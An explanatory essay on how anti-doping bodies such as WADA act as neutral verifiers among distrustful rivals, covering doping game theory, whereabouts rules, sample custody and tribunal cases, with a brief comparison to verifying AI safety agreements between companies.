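# Anti-doping agencies as neutral verifiers among competitors who distrust one another

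## Why rival athletes need an outside verifier, and who does the checking

Doping is the use of prohibited drugs or methods to improve performance in sport. *Doping*, a history from the Danish sports governance initiative Play the Game, reports that the American runner Tom Hicks took strychnine with brandy during the 1904 Olympic marathon and broke no rule by doing so. The first Olympic drug tests came in 1964, and the International Olympic Committee (IOC) first listed banned substances for the 1968 Games. Today the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) keeps one list for nearly all organised sport. A substance belongs on the list if it meets two of three conditions: it enhances performance, it endangers health, or it violates the "spirit of sport".

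Anti-doping agencies collect urine and blood from athletes, send the samples to laboratories and bring cases against those who break the rules. They act as verifiers, checking compliance for competitors, and often nations, that suspect one another of cheating. Companies that train frontier AI models would need a similar verifier if they agreed on safety limits, since each would give something up by keeping the agreement and none could easily see whether the others kept it.

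### The doping game

Athletes who want a clean sport cannot simply agree to have one. *The Economics of Doping* (Berentsen, 2002) models two athletes who secretly and simultaneously decide whether to take a drug before they compete. The winner gets a prize and the loser gets nothing. An athlete who dopes must pay for the drug, risk their health and act against their own dislike of cheating. If both dope, the effects cancel out and each wins as often as if neither had.

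In this hypothetical example, two equally good athletes compete for a prize worth 100. Doping costs 10, and a doped athlete always beats a clean one. The first figure in each cell is athlete A's expected payoff and the second is athlete B's.

| | B stays clean | B dopes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays clean** | 50, 50 | 0, 90 |
| **A dopes** | 90, 0 | 40, 40 |

A gains 40 by doping whether or not B dopes, and the same is true for B. Both therefore dope and end up with 40 each, when they could have had 50 each by staying clean. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both would sign a promise to stay clean, but they would break it if nobody could check.

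Berentsen's main contribution was to show what happens when one athlete is better than the other. A drug then helps the underdog more, so it may be worth taking for the underdog but not for the favourite. In that case, the underdog wants to dope against a clean favourite, and the favourite then wants to dope in response. Once the favourite dopes, the underdog no longer finds the drug worth taking, and once the underdog is clean, the favourite prefers to be clean too. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so each athlete dopes with some probability. The favourite can be more likely than the underdog to dope and still win less often than without the drug. Neither athlete expects to do better in any of the model's equilibria than if the drug did not exist, which is why both might welcome a verifier.

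### How much detection is enough

Testing changes the calculation. Suppose doping brings an athlete a gain G, compared with staying clean, if nobody detects it, and a loss L if somebody does. L includes the ban, the forfeited prize and the damage to reputation. If p is the probability of detection, the expected gain from doping is (1 − p)G − pL. This is positive, and doping pays, as long as

p < G / (G + L).

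If an athlete gains G = 100 from undetected doping and loses L = 400 when caught, the expected gain from doping is zero at a detection rate of 100/500, or 20%. At 15% the athlete expects to gain 85 − 60 = 25 by doping, and at 25% to lose 25.

The threshold can be high when the prize is large. Brown (2008), in *The Doping Game*, gave a worked example for *Scientific American* in which winning the Tour de France is worth $10 million, a season of riding on level terms is worth $1 million and getting caught costs $1 million. At a 10% chance of detection, a rider with clean rivals expects $8.9 million from doping and $1 million from riding clean. In the formula, G is $9 million and L is $2 million (the penalty plus the lost season), so doping pays until detection reaches about 82%. Brown then raised the penalty to $5 million, which by itself lowers the threshold only to 60%. The reformed sport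 in the example deters doping because it also assumes 90% detection.

Much heavier penalties can make up for weak testing only up to a point. Berentsen noted that a lifetime ban is a natural upper limit. Tests also sometimes return false positives, so heavier sanctions make competing riskier for honest athletes, and an underdog with little chance of winning may reasonably stay at home. Berentsen showed that for some combinations of talent and test accuracy, no single sanction both deters the underdog from doping and leaves competing worthwhile, and proposed punishing winners more heavily than losers. Deterrence therefore depends in large part on p. Athletes also have to believe that p applies to their rivals, since an athlete who thinks the others go untested faces the same incentives as in the table above.

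### Why the federations could not do it themselves

International federations run the individual sports, and for decades they were the obvious bodies to do the testing, but their incentives were poor. *Nobody's Innocent* (Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp, 2016) adds customers, meaning spectators, sponsors and broadcasters, to the usual game between athlete and inspector. In its example, an organiser with a doped athlete gets a payoff of 8 from testing and 5 from looking away, provided that customers stay whatever happens. Some testing then takes place, and the athlete dopes one time in four. If customers desert the sport after a scandal, the organiser gets only 4 from exposing the athlete, so looking away is better. The athlete knows this and dopes without facing serious tests, which means that customers who punish scandals increase doping.

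In this model, letting the public see whether serious tests took place makes an outcome without doping possible, but does not rule out one with doping. Buechel and colleagues also counted WADA among the "organisers", arguing that anti-doping agencies depend on the sports bodies and share their interests. If they are right, moving the tests to an outside body helps only to the extent that this body does not itself suffer when it finds doping.

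Cycling shows how a sport can fail to police itself. Its world federation, the Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), commissioned an independent inquiry into its own past. Marty, Nicholson and Haas (2015), in *Report to the President of the Union Cycliste Internationale*, found that the federation's leaders had known doping was endemic and had followed a policy of "containment" until about 2006. The federation announced sample collections in advance and left riders unattended after notifying them, which gave them time to adapt. It also let Laurent Brochard in 1997 and Lance Armstrong in 1999 escape sanctions with backdated prescriptions. The inquiry found no evidence that Armstrong had paid to hide a positive test, as had been alleged, and it did not accuse the leadership of knowingly letting dopers carry on. It blamed a concern for the sport's image and a presidency that nobody in the organisation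 could check.

Other federations had simpler excuses. Many lacked the money for testing, and an athlete who was wrongly disqualified might sue for ruinous damages, as an article from about 2002 in the Canadian magazine Policy Options explained. The IOC had clearer rules but controlled only one event, which lasted roughly two weeks every four years. Governments were hardly better placed to take over, because some, East Germany's above all, had organised the most sophisticated doping programmes of the 1970s and 1980s.

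### From the 1998 Tour de France to WADA

The French state forced cycling to confront doping in 1998. Three days before that year's Tour de France, customs agents searched the car of Willy Voet, a masseur with the Festina team, and found growth hormone, testosterone, amphetamines and erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that increases the number of red blood cells. Police then found records of a systematic doping programme on the team doctor's computer, and Festina had to leave the race. According to Play the Game, the remaining riders twice sat down in protest at the police raids, not the doping, and fewer than 100 of the 189 starters finished in Paris.

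Other sports could see that police might investigate them next. The IOC member who proposed a new agency described the bargaining in a speech published as Play the Game's *New horizons or deja vue?* (2000). The original plan divided the board into six equal blocks, among them athletes, federations, sponsors and governments, so that no group could control it. Governments rejected this at a world conference in Lausanne in February 1999 and demanded half the seats. The IOC member agreed, on condition that they also paid half the costs. According to *The Establishment of the World Anti-Doping Agency*, the IOC had tried to steer the process to reinforce its own leading position. But the governments' veto forced it to give up part of its control, according to *Legitimacy and Field Configuring Events*.

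A criminal investigation led to the creation of WADA on 10 November 1999 as a private foundation under Swiss law. Governments and the Olympic Movement fund and run it jointly. In *The dynamics of de-delegation*, Geeraert (2020) calls WADA's creation the only case in which authority in international sport has moved back from private sports bodies.

### A private rulebook and a treaty

WADA is a private foundation and cannot make law, so its authority over athletes rests on consent. Its World Anti-Doping Code first took effect in 2004, and the 2021 version applies until a new one replaces it on 1 January 2027. Federations, national agencies, Olympic committees and event organisers accept the Code as Signatories and build it into their own rules. Athletes then accept those rules as a condition of taking part, much as footballers accept the offside rule. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026)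 describes anti-doping rules as sport rules, distinct from criminal and civil law.

Signatories must copy some parts of the Code without substantive change, including the list of violations, the burdens of proof and the penalties. Otherwise a runner in one country could face more lenient rules than a rival in another. International Standards, which rank below the Code but are also binding, cover matters such as testing and laboratories. There are eight now, and a ninth, on intelligence and investigations, will be added in 2027, according to *The World Anti-Doping Code*, a guide from UKAD, the British national agency. A Signatory that falls short risks being found non-compliant.

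Governments do not sign the Code, because it is the rulebook of a private foundation. They committed themselves to its principles instead through a UNESCO treaty, the International Convention against Doping in Sport. The treaty dates from October 2005, entered into force in February 2007 and had 192 states parties by October 2025, according to Drishti IAS's *International Convention Against Doping in Sport* (2025). Sports bodies need governments for things they cannot do themselves, such as prosecuting traffickers and giving testers visas at short notice.

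### Who does what

WADA is mostly a supervisor. The everyday work falls to others.

| Body | Main work |
|---|---|
| WADA | Writes the Code and the standards, accredits laboratories, monitors Signatories, appeals against decisions it thinks wrong |
| International federations | Govern each sport worldwide, test its leading athletes, can appeal |
| National agencies | Test a country's athletes and usually bring their cases first |
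| International Testing Agency (ITA) | Runs testing for federations and major events that hand it over |
| Accredited laboratories | Analyse samples and report what they contain, without deciding guilt |
| Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) | Hears appeals and compliance disputes in Lausanne |

A federation that hands its testing to the ITA remains fully responsible under the Code for how the ITA does it.

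The case of Erriyon Knighton, an American sprinter who won silver over 200 metres at the 2023 World Championships, involved most of these bodies. In March 2024 he gave a sample outside competition. The laboratory found epitrenbolone, which the body produces from the anabolic steroid trenbolone, and reported an adverse analytical finding, which is not yet a verdict. A provisional suspension began on 12 April, and the United States Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) charged him on 28 May. According to Flashscore's *American sprinter Erriyon Knighton handed four-year ban for doping violation*, USADA sought a sanction, but an American arbitration tribunal accepted that contaminated meat was to blame and found no fault or negligence. His suspension ended on 19 June.

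Two other bodies had the right to appeal that decision, which would have been final in many systems. WADA and World Athletics, the sport's federation, appealed to CAS, arguing that the meat explanation was statistically impossible. WADA called several experts, including some who had earlier given evidence for USADA. The newspaper Dawn reported that the judges found no proof that oxtail imported into the United States was likely to contain enough trenbolone to explain the result. On 12 September 2025, about eighteen months after the test, CAS (2025) announced a four-year ban for Knighton, with credit for the weeks he had already served. His agent complained that he was being punished for choosing the wrong restaurant, according to SuperSport's *Banned US sprinter Knighton punished for choosing wrong restaurant says agent*.

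The appeal matters for trust between nations because it gave the final decision to CAS. Athletes from other countries did not have to rely on an American tribunal's judgment of an American medal hope, and Knighton did not have to rely on WADA's.

### Strict liability

No one had to prove that Knighton meant to take a steroid. Under the Code's rule of strict liability, athletes are responsible for any banned substance a laboratory finds in their bodies, whether or not they intended it, knew of it or were careless. For most substances, any quantity counts as a violation. The proof is sufficient if a second part of the sample, the B sample, confirms the first result, or if the athlete waives that analysis.

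Fault becomes relevant when the panel sets the penalty. Athletes who prove they were not at fault avoid a ban, and those who prove they were not significantly at fault can get a shorter one. According to WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, the 2021 Code prescribes a four-year ban for the class of substances that includes anabolic steroids, unless the athlete proves that the use was not intentional. This is why the argument at CAS was about whether the steroid came from oxtail. The athlete, who was the one person likely to know how the steroid got into their body, had to explain it.

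Requiring proof of intent can weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, doping is worth the risk when the detection rate is below 20%. Suppose tests catch 25% of dopers, which is enough to deter them. If the agency also had to prove intent, and managed it in only half of those cases, the chance of punishment would fall to 12.5% and doping would be worth the risk again. To prove intent, investigators would need access to private messages, suppliers and doctors, which a sports body usually lacks. A suspicious foreign rival would also find a chemical result easier to accept than a judgement about somebody's state of mind.

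Strict liability also punishes athletes who really did eat the wrong meal. Patel, Haberlin-Chambers and Brecker, in *The Anti-Doping Dilemma*, describe a professional boxer who received four years despite arguing that he had not knowingly taken anything, and they report calls for penalties that track culpability more closely. The objection has force, and it also limits heavy sanctions in Berentsen's model, because every innocent athlete bears some of the risk. But a general requirement to prove intent would give much of the protection to guilty athletes, who can also say that they do not know how the drug got there. The Code does require proof of intent for attempted use, where there may be no substance in the athlete's body.

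## Whereabouts rules and tests without notice

A laboratory can find a drug only while some trace of it remains in the athlete's body, and the benefit often lasts longer. An athlete who builds muscle with steroids in winter can keep much of it and still test clean at the summer championships. WADA made this argument to the European Court of Human Rights in *National Federation of Sportspersons' Associations and Unions (FNASS) and Others v. France* (2018), a case that French athletes brought against unannounced testing. It added that some athletes took doses of EPO or steroids too small for competition tests to detect.

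Even a short warning can give an athlete time to hide doping by drinking large amounts of water, diluting their blood or swapping their urine for somebody else's. Testers therefore have to arrive unannounced, often at the athlete's home and months before any competition, so they need to know where the athlete will be.

### The registered testing pool

Each federation and national agency puts the athletes it wants to follow most closely in a registered testing pool. WADA's *2027 International Standard for Testing*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, reserves this pool for leading athletes in high-risk sports. The federation or agency must plan at least three out-of-competition tests a year for each of them. Lower-risk athletes go into a separate "testing pool", with fewer planned tests and lighter reporting duties.

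Athletes have no right to know why an agency put them in its testing pool. WADA can inspect the agency's criteria and order it to add or remove names. If WADA lacked this power, a national agency could protect a star athlete by leaving them out of the pool.

RUSADA, the Russian national agency, had 742 athletes in its pool in 2024, according to its answers in the Council of Europe's *Implementation of anti-doping policies in 2024*. It collected 5,561 urine samples outside competition that year across its whole national programme.

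### What athletes have to file

Athletes in the registered testing pool report where they will be for the next three months. They do this in ADAMS, WADA's online database, by the 15th of the month before each quarter begins. For every day they give:

- a 60-minute slot between 5 a.m. and 11 p.m., and the place where a tester can find them for all of it
- the address where they will sleep
- their main training location, if they plan to train

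They also submit a competition schedule, a recent photograph and a phone number. Few athletes know where they will be eleven weeks ahead, so they file their best guess and correct it as soon as their plans change. Each entry must be precise enough for a stranger to find the athlete. WADA gives "running in the Black Forest" as an example of an entry that is too vague. A coach or manager may file for the athlete, but the athlete is responsible for any mistakes.

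Testers can also come outside the 60-minute slot, although an athlete's absence counts as a missed test only during it. Having to be at one known place each day makes the athlete easier to find at other times. If testers came only during the slot, the athlete would have 23 safe hours after each one, which would help anyone taking small doses that clear quickly. Agencies must therefore try to test each pool member outside the slot at least once a year, unless intelligence gives them reason not to.

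### When the tester cannot find the athlete

A tester who arrives during the slot and can't find the athlete stays until the slot ends and makes reasonable efforts to locate them. With five minutes left, the tester should phone the athlete. An athlete who is close by can still give a sample, but the tester then records the time between the call and the meeting, because the call gave the athlete notice. An athlete who cannot get there in time has missed the test, even if the tester finds them later that day and collects a sample.

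The tester has five days to report the failed attempt. In athletics, the Athletics Integrity Unit (AIU), which runs the sport's anti-doping programme, then checks whether the tester followed the procedure before it records a failure, according to its *2027 World Anti Doping Code FAQs*. The athlete can also dispute the tester's account in writing, but cannot rely on the fact that nobody phoned. If the AIU still wants to record the failure, the athlete can ask for a review by someone who had no part in the decision.

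Athletes who ignore the letters lose this protection. In the CAS case *WADA v. RUSADA & Ilya Bogatyrev*, the ITA wrote to the athlete in October 2020 about an apparent missed test. It sent a reminder on 12 January 2021 and gave him another week. He did not answer, and on 16 February the ITA treated his silence as acceptance and recorded his second missed test in twelve months.

### Three failures in twelve months

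A whereabouts failure is either a missed test or a filing failure, in which the athlete's information was late, incomplete or wrong. Any three within twelve months are a doping violation, even without proof that the athlete took anything. The Code's standard ban is two years, which a panel can cut to one if the athlete was less at fault.

The Spanish runner Mohamed Katir had three whereabouts failures between February and October 2023. According to the AIU's *WA v Katir* (2024), the first was a filing failure because he had not updated his information promptly when his plans changed. In Sport Resolutions' *World Athletics v Mehdi Frere*, the tribunal gave Frere, also a runner, the full two-year ban for three missed tests. He had two earlier failures on his record, from 2021 and 2022, and the panel thought he had enough experience to know the rules. In May 2024, the UCI's tribunal banned a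 cyclist for 17 months, and the decision then went to CAS.

World Athletics accused the Nigerian hurdler Tobi Amusan of three whereabouts failures, but its disciplinary tribunal cleared her. World Athletics and WADA both appealed, seeking a two-year ban. CAS dismissed both appeals after a hearing in January 2024, TheNiche reported.

National panels may be too lenient with their own athletes. The Russian Alexey Slepov had two missed tests and a filing failure within twelve months. According to Doping.nl's *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA) & Alexey Slepov*, he admitted the violation and did not ask for leniency, but RUSADA's disciplinary committee shortened the standard ban on its own initiative. As in the Knighton case, the national panel's decision was not final. WADA appealed to CAS in April 2022 and asked for a two-year ban, and the arbitrator confirmed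 the violation.

### The chance of catching a single dose

Suppose a drug is detectable for d days after an athlete takes it once, and the athlete gets n tests a year on random days. Each test has a chance of d/365 of falling inside the detection window, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − d/365)^n.

With a 10-day window and six tests, this is 1 − (1 − 10/365)^6, or about 15%. The table gives the result for other values.

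| Tests a year | 2-day window | 10-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 8% | 23% |
| 6 | 3% | 15% | 40% |
| 12 | 6% | 28% | 64% |
| 25 | 13% | 50% | 88% |

In the earlier example of the doping game, doping stopped being worthwhile at a detection rate of 20%. With a 10-day detection window, reaching that rate takes nine random tests per athlete a year; six are too few. A 50% chance of catching the dose takes 25. For the 742 athletes in RUSADA's pool, that would mean 18,550 tests a year, more than three times the number of urine samples it collected outside competition in 2024.

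The formula understates the chance of catching athletes who dope repeatedly. Five doses whose detection windows do not overlap leave an athlete detectable for 50 days, and six tests then have a 59% chance of catching them. But the formula also assumes that the laboratory never misses the drug and that the athlete is always available to be tested, which overstates the chance of detection.

The second assumption is weak. A doping athlete who hears the doorbell at a bad moment may not answer and instead accept a missed test, since the first two in any twelve months carry no ban. Deliberate evasion is itself a violation, but the agency has to prove it. A ban after one missed test would remove this option, but it would also catch many forgetful athletes. If an honest athlete faces six attempts a year during the slot and has a 5% chance of missing each one, the chance of at least one miss is 26%,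 while the chance of three or more is about 0.2%. Agencies can reduce the problem by trying again quickly, because a test the next morning may still fall within a 10-day window.

### Putting tests where the risk is

Agencies can also raise the odds of catching doping by targeting their tests instead of testing at random. Every year they must assess which sports carry the most risk, based on how much a drug would improve performance, how much money or national prestige is at stake, and what investigators have heard. WADA notes that few positive results don't show that a sport is low-risk unless it has been tested properly.

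Agencies then consider individual athletes. They may give an athlete higher priority for testing because of a sudden improvement, an injury, a contract about to end, a coach with a doping history or frequent last-minute changes to whereabouts filings. They do not need to suspect the athlete of doping. A significant share of tests must go to athletes chosen this way, and the rest go to athletes selected at random.

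The timing of tests greatly affects the chance of detection. Suppose a drug is only worth taking during a 60-day training block, and its 10-day detection window falls wholly inside the block. If the agency puts all six of its tests there, the chance of detection rises from 15% to 67%. But an athlete who works this out can dope during the rest of the year without risk. If the agency keeps two of the six tests for the other 305 days, the chance of detection inside the block is still 52%, and the athlete can no longer be sure that any week will be free of tests. This is why WADA wants agencies to vary times and places and to test in the off-season.

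Testing some athletes more than others helps in a similar way, provided that the agency chooses them well. Suppose ten athletes in a pool of 100 each take one dose that is detectable for 10 days, and the agency can afford 600 tests. If everyone gets six tests, the agency can expect to catch 1.5 of the ten. If it instead gives 18 tests each to the 20 athletes it considers most suspicious and three each to the other 80, it can expect to catch 3.3, provided that eight of the ten dopers are among the 20. If its suspicions are no better than chance and only two of the dopers are among the 20, it can expect to catch 1.4, slightly fewer than with equal testing.

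Targeting therefore depends on good information, and agencies may not spend much on gathering it. RUSADA told the Council of Europe that it spent 0.27% of its 2024 budget of €7.2 million, or roughly €20,000, on intelligence and investigations, excluding staff costs. It spent 72% on testing and sample analysis.

### The privacy objection

The whereabouts system places heavy demands on people whom nobody has accused of anything. French football, rugby, handball and basketball players, their unions and the cyclist Jeannie Longo challenged it under the right to respect for private and family life. Testers could visit athletes at weekends or while they were on holiday or sick leave. One player complained that his children often saw inspectors on the doorstep at 6 a.m., and that the French agency planned to keep him in the testing pool for five years although he had never missed a test. The players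 argued that testers could already find them at their clubs for eleven months of the year.

The European Court of Human Rights accepted much of this. It found that the rules forced athletes to plan their private lives months ahead, and that some had to choose between the peaceful enjoyment of their homes and a possible penalty. WADA had told the court that athletes remained free for 23 hours a day, but the rules also require them to report where they sleep.

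But in January 2018 the court found no violation. It gave weight to the dangers of doping, fairness towards other athletes and the international consensus in favour of unannounced tests. It also cited safeguards in French law: athletes chose the place for their daily hour, they could challenge their inclusion in the pool in court, and inclusion lasted one year unless the agency renewed it. The court considered that the players had not shown that testing only at training grounds would be enough when drugs disappear so quickly.

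It is hard for athletes to prove that a gentler system would work, but on this point the length of detection windows supports the court. With three weeks of holiday free from tests, an athlete could take a drug with a 10-day detection window in the first week and test negative on returning. The court's argument was weaker when it attributed the low number of positive tests partly to deterrence. Deterrence may well play a part, but tests that miss most doping would also produce few positives.

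The judgment leaves some questions about the current rules open. The judges said that repeated renewals gave "cause for concern", and they relied on the French one-year limit. WADA's 2027 standard has no such limit. Agencies must review their lists periodically, but athletes stay in the pool until an agency removes them or they retire. At the time, France also counted failures over eighteen months and required the daily slot to fall between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m.

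Athletes also have to trust WADA to keep the information safe. In 2016 hackers broke into ADAMS and published athletes' confidential medical exemptions. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the intrusion.

### What changes in 2027

The second draft of the 2027 standard removed athletes' duty to file a daily training location with rough times, according to WADA's *Summary of major changes IST second draft*. The final version restores part of that duty. Athletes must name one main training location, without times, and need to correct it only if they can no longer train there. This gives testers a second place to look during the day and intrudes less on athletes' privacy than daily filing. The 2027 standard also recommends the phone call in the last five minutes, which earlier rules left to the tester's discretion.

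WADA also wants to keep whereabouts information for ten years, because investigators increasingly use it to detect violations. An old filing could show that an athlete was in the same town as a supplier. WADA asked athletes about the plan in 2025, and more than 600 athletes and athlete commissions took part in the wider consultation. According to the *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*, 32% of respondents had concerns about the ten-year period, 43% had none and 25% were unsure. WADA kept it in the third draft of its data protection standard.

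## Collecting, sealing and tracking a sample

A surprise test is useful only if the urine that reaches the laboratory is the athlete's own and nobody has altered it on the way. An athlete may try to hand over somebody else's urine. A tester, courier or laboratory worker may also tamper with the sample to protect a favourite or frame a rival. Both the athlete and the athlete's competitors need to be able to trust the collection procedure, so the athlete handles the sample until it is sealed while an official watches.

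Aleksei Mokrov, a Russian tennis player ranked 1,404th in the world, gave a urine sample on 26 November 2024 at a minor tournament in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt. According to the *Decision of the Independent Panel* from the International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA), which runs anti-doping in tennis, he sealed the sample himself in two bottles. The sample, numbered 1458019, reached an accredited laboratory in Montreal on 2 December.

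WADA's *International Standard for Testing and Investigations* (*ISTI*, 2022) took effect in January 2023 and set the rules for collecting a sample. A new version replaced it in 2026, but the main changes concern blood, according to WADA's *Summary of Major Changes from the 2023 ISTI to the 2026 ISTI*.

### From notification to the sealed bottles

An agency may reveal which athletes it will test only to people who strictly need to know. The athlete should normally be the first person outside that group to be told, and a national federation cannot demand advance notice to send a representative. At a competition, the tester notifies athletes after they finish competing. The tester must prove their own authority and identity, which protects athletes from impostors, and must confirm the athlete's identity, which prevents a clean substitute from taking the test. Nobody with a conflict of interest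 in the outcome may collect samples.

After notification, a tester or chaperone keeps the athlete in sight until the session ends. The athlete can still attend a medal ceremony, talk to journalists or warm down, as long as someone keeps watching. The sample must be the first urine the athlete passes after notification, and an athlete left alone for ten minutes could get rid of that urine or fetch a substitute. The athlete may bring a representative and an interpreter, so there is a witness on the athlete's side if the tester later gives a different account.

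The athlete then picks one of several collection vessels, checks that its seal is intact and can swap it for another. This protects against a tester planting a drug. If the tester has contaminated one vessel out of ten, an athlete who picks at random has a 10% chance of taking it. To be certain, the tester would have to contaminate all ten, and the nine unused vessels would be evidence.

Passing the urine is the most intrusive step. A tester of the same gender must have a clear view of it leaving the athlete's body, and can tell the athlete to remove or adjust clothing. Otherwise, an athlete could pour clean urine from a hidden container. The representative is not allowed to watch. Athletes first wash their hands, with water only, or wear gloves. They keep control of the vessel until they have sealed the sample, so that the tester has no chance to add anything.

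Next, the athlete chooses a kit with an A and a B bottle and checks with the tester that all the code numbers match. The athlete pours at least 30 ml of urine into the B bottle and at least 60 ml into the A bottle, then closes both. The tester checks the seals in front of the athlete and measures the density of the urine left in the vessel. If it is too dilute, the athlete has to give another sample, so drinking a lot of water is a poor way to hide a drug.

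The laboratory keeps the B bottle to check a positive result. This protects the athlete against mix-ups and contamination in the laboratory, and against anyone who tampers with only one of the two bottles. If somebody puts a drug in the vessel before the athlete fills the bottles, both will contain it, and the B bottle offers no protection. Only the choice of equipment and the athlete's control of the vessel guard against this.

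### A number and a signed form

The bottles carry a number and no name. The tester writes this number next to the athlete's name on the doping control form, and the laboratory receives no document that identifies the athlete. A laboratory worker who wants to help a compatriot or harm a rival therefore should not know which bottle to pick.

The sample's anonymity is far from complete. Laboratories learn the athlete's sport and gender, the date, whether the test took place at a competition and which medicines the athlete declared. In a small event, that might be enough to guess who the athlete is. The athlete also gets a copy of the form, and anyone who passes its number to the laboratory reveals whose sample it is. Anonymity protects much better against a dishonest individual than against a conspiracy that includes the athlete.

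The form also records each side's account while memories are fresh. It lists when the tester notified the athlete, when the athlete arrived and when the bottles were sealed. Athletes list the medicines and supplements they have taken in the past seven days and can write down complaints about the session. The athlete and the tester both sign at the end. This makes it hard for an athlete who signed without comment to claim months later that the seal was loose, or for a tester to deny a written complaint.

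### From Egypt to Montreal

After the athlete leaves, the chain of custody has to show where the sample was and who could access it. The tester records where the bottles are stored and who has access to them, and sends them to the laboratory by an authorised route as soon as possible. When the bottles arrive, the laboratory must report anything irregular about their condition. If a sample has gone missing or someone may have tampered with it, the agency checks the records and considers whether to void the sample.

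Mokrov's bottles took six days to arrive. Delay and heat can degrade urine, but the rules at the time set no fixed deadline. From January 2027, WADA's standard requires agencies to ship urine within seven days of collection unless the delay is beyond their control.

The Montreal laboratory found a breakdown product of the anabolic steroid nandrolone in the A bottle. On 27 January 2025 the ITIA told Mokrov about the result and his right to watch the laboratory open the B bottle. He could not get to Canada in time, so on 11 February he and two witnesses of his choice watched by video, while an independent observer attended in person. Staff opened the bottle, took out what they needed and resealed it. The second analysis gave practically the same result as the first.

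Because of the collection procedure, nobody disputed that the urine was Mokrov's by the time the case reached a tribunal. The two sides argued about chemistry instead.

### What a tamper-evident bottle promises

A tamper-evident bottle has to show whether somebody has opened it, so that a substitution can be detected. It need not be impossible to open, since laboratories must be able to open it. This works only if nobody can open the bottle without leaving a trace, and nobody can replace it with a convincing copy. WADA therefore also requires a unique number and a built-in security feature that proves the bottle is genuine.

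In January 2018 the accredited laboratory in Cologne warned WADA that people might be able to open a new model of sample bottle by hand after it had been frozen. The Swiss manufacturer Berlinger had introduced the bottle only the previous September, after the Russian scandal had cast doubt on earlier models. The fault was serious because laboratories freeze samples that they want to keep.

Shortly before the Winter Olympics in PyeongChang, Berlinger stopped making the new bottle, and WADA advised agencies to go back to the 2016 model, which testers then used at the Games. For samples already sealed in the faulty design, agencies had to rely more heavily on their records of who had handled the bottles.

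WADA's 2023 rules require urine bottles to withstand −80°C and at least three cycles of freezing and thawing. An accredited institution independent of the manufacturer must test the bottles, and must retest them after any change to the material or the seal. From 2027, bottles must also remain functional for at least ten years after the athlete seals them.

Independent tests can show that a bottle resists the methods the testers thought to try. They are weaker evidence that it would resist a state security service with several months and a supply of spare bottles. Officials helped by such a service swapped samples at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Protecting a sample therefore depends on the rest of the chain of custody as well as the seal, and ideally the people in that chain do not all answer to the same government.

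### Who has to prove that a mistake mattered

Testers make mistakes, and many small ones are possible. WADA lists 30 items that they must record at a session. If each had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 26% of sessions would contain at least one error. If any error voided the result, about a quarter of athletes who tested positive could escape punishment, and a corrupt tester could protect an athlete by leaving a box blank.

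The Code therefore asks whether the mistake could have produced the result. The burden of proof moves in two stages:

1. The athlete must show that somebody departed from the rules for collecting, handling or analysing the sample, and that this could reasonably have caused the adverse analytical finding.
2. If the athlete succeeds, the agency must prove that the departure did not cause it.

If a tester forgets to offer the athlete a copy of the form, the result stands, because that mistake could not have put a steroid in the bottle. If the bottle arrives with a broken seal, somebody could have added the steroid on the way, and the agency has to prove that nobody did.

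Mokrov tried to meet the first stage by attacking the analysis. He mainly argued that the laboratory had prepared its control samples differently from his own, making the comparison unreliable. The tribunal found no breach of the rules and added that the difference could not have caused the result. Mokrov's expert also listed errors in the laboratory's paperwork, including a corrected sample number. Sample numbers matter because the system identifies athletes only by number, but the tribunal was satisfied that the laboratory had documented the correction properly.

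He received a four-year ban in October 2025.

Mokrov's lawyers also objected to the witnesses against him. Two worked for the laboratory whose analysis he was challenging, and the third worked for another WADA-accredited laboratory, which, they argued, would not want to damage the system's credibility. The tribunal found all three credible and noted that a code of ethics obliges laboratory staff to give independent evidence. Athletes are still at a disadvantage, because the Code presumes that accredited laboratories follow the rules, and the people best placed to help an athlete show otherwise often work in one. This probably made little difference in Mokrov's case, since he could call two experts of his own and the B bottle's result matched the A bottle's.

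The two-stage rule does not help athletes who never let a sample leave with the testers, because there is no laboratory result that a mistake could have caused. Disputes about refusals therefore depend on whether the athlete had a good enough reason to refuse. In two prominent cases, the athletes argued that the testers had not properly identified themselves.

### Sun Yang and the smashed container

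A drug-testing team visited Sun Yang, a Chinese swimmer and three-time Olympic champion, at home on the night of 4 September 2018. The team came from a private company that worked for FINA, the world swimming federation. It consisted of an officer in charge, a nurse to draw blood and a male assistant to witness the urine sample.

Sun gave blood, but then questioned the team's papers and objected to the assistant, who had taken pictures of him. The company had a general letter of authority from FINA that named neither Sun nor the individual testers. The assistant could show only his national identity card, and Sun's side did not accept the nurse's certificate as proof of her qualifications. Sun refused to let the assistant watch him, so nobody could witness a urine sample. After hours of argument, a guard smashed a container that held the blood, and the team left without a usable sample.

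Sun argued that every member of the team needed individual proof of authority, and that without it there had been no valid collection for him to refuse or tamper with. FINA's doping panel agreed and cleared him in January 2019. WADA appealed to CAS, arguing that the standard required only a general authorisation and that an athlete with doubts should hand over the sample and complain afterwards.

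CAS sided with WADA in February 2020 and banned Sun for eight years because he had an earlier violation. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court then set the award aside because one arbitrator's Twitter posts about China raised doubts about his impartiality. A new CAS panel again found against Sun in June 2021 but reduced the ban to four years and three months.

CAS also took account of Sun's experience. ITIA's *Decision of the Independent Panel* (2026), which concerns a later tennis case, quotes CAS as noting that he had been through at least 180 tests. He knew how to object without stopping the test, because he had used the comments box to complain about a session in October 2017, where the officer in charge of the disputed test had been the chaperone.

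WADA's argument is stronger because a tribunal can disregard a sample stored in a laboratory if the testers turn out to have lacked authority, but nobody can recover the information in a sample that the athlete has destroyed or never gave. However, this requires athletes to give blood to strangers first and check their authority later, and Sun's demand for better papers was not absurd. The 2023 standard required photo identification only from the officer in charge. WADA's 2027 standard extends the requirement to the whole team, except for some volunteers at events, and everyone must also carry a badge stating their role. It also makes explicit that the authorisation need not name the athlete.

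### Vondroušová and the tester at the door

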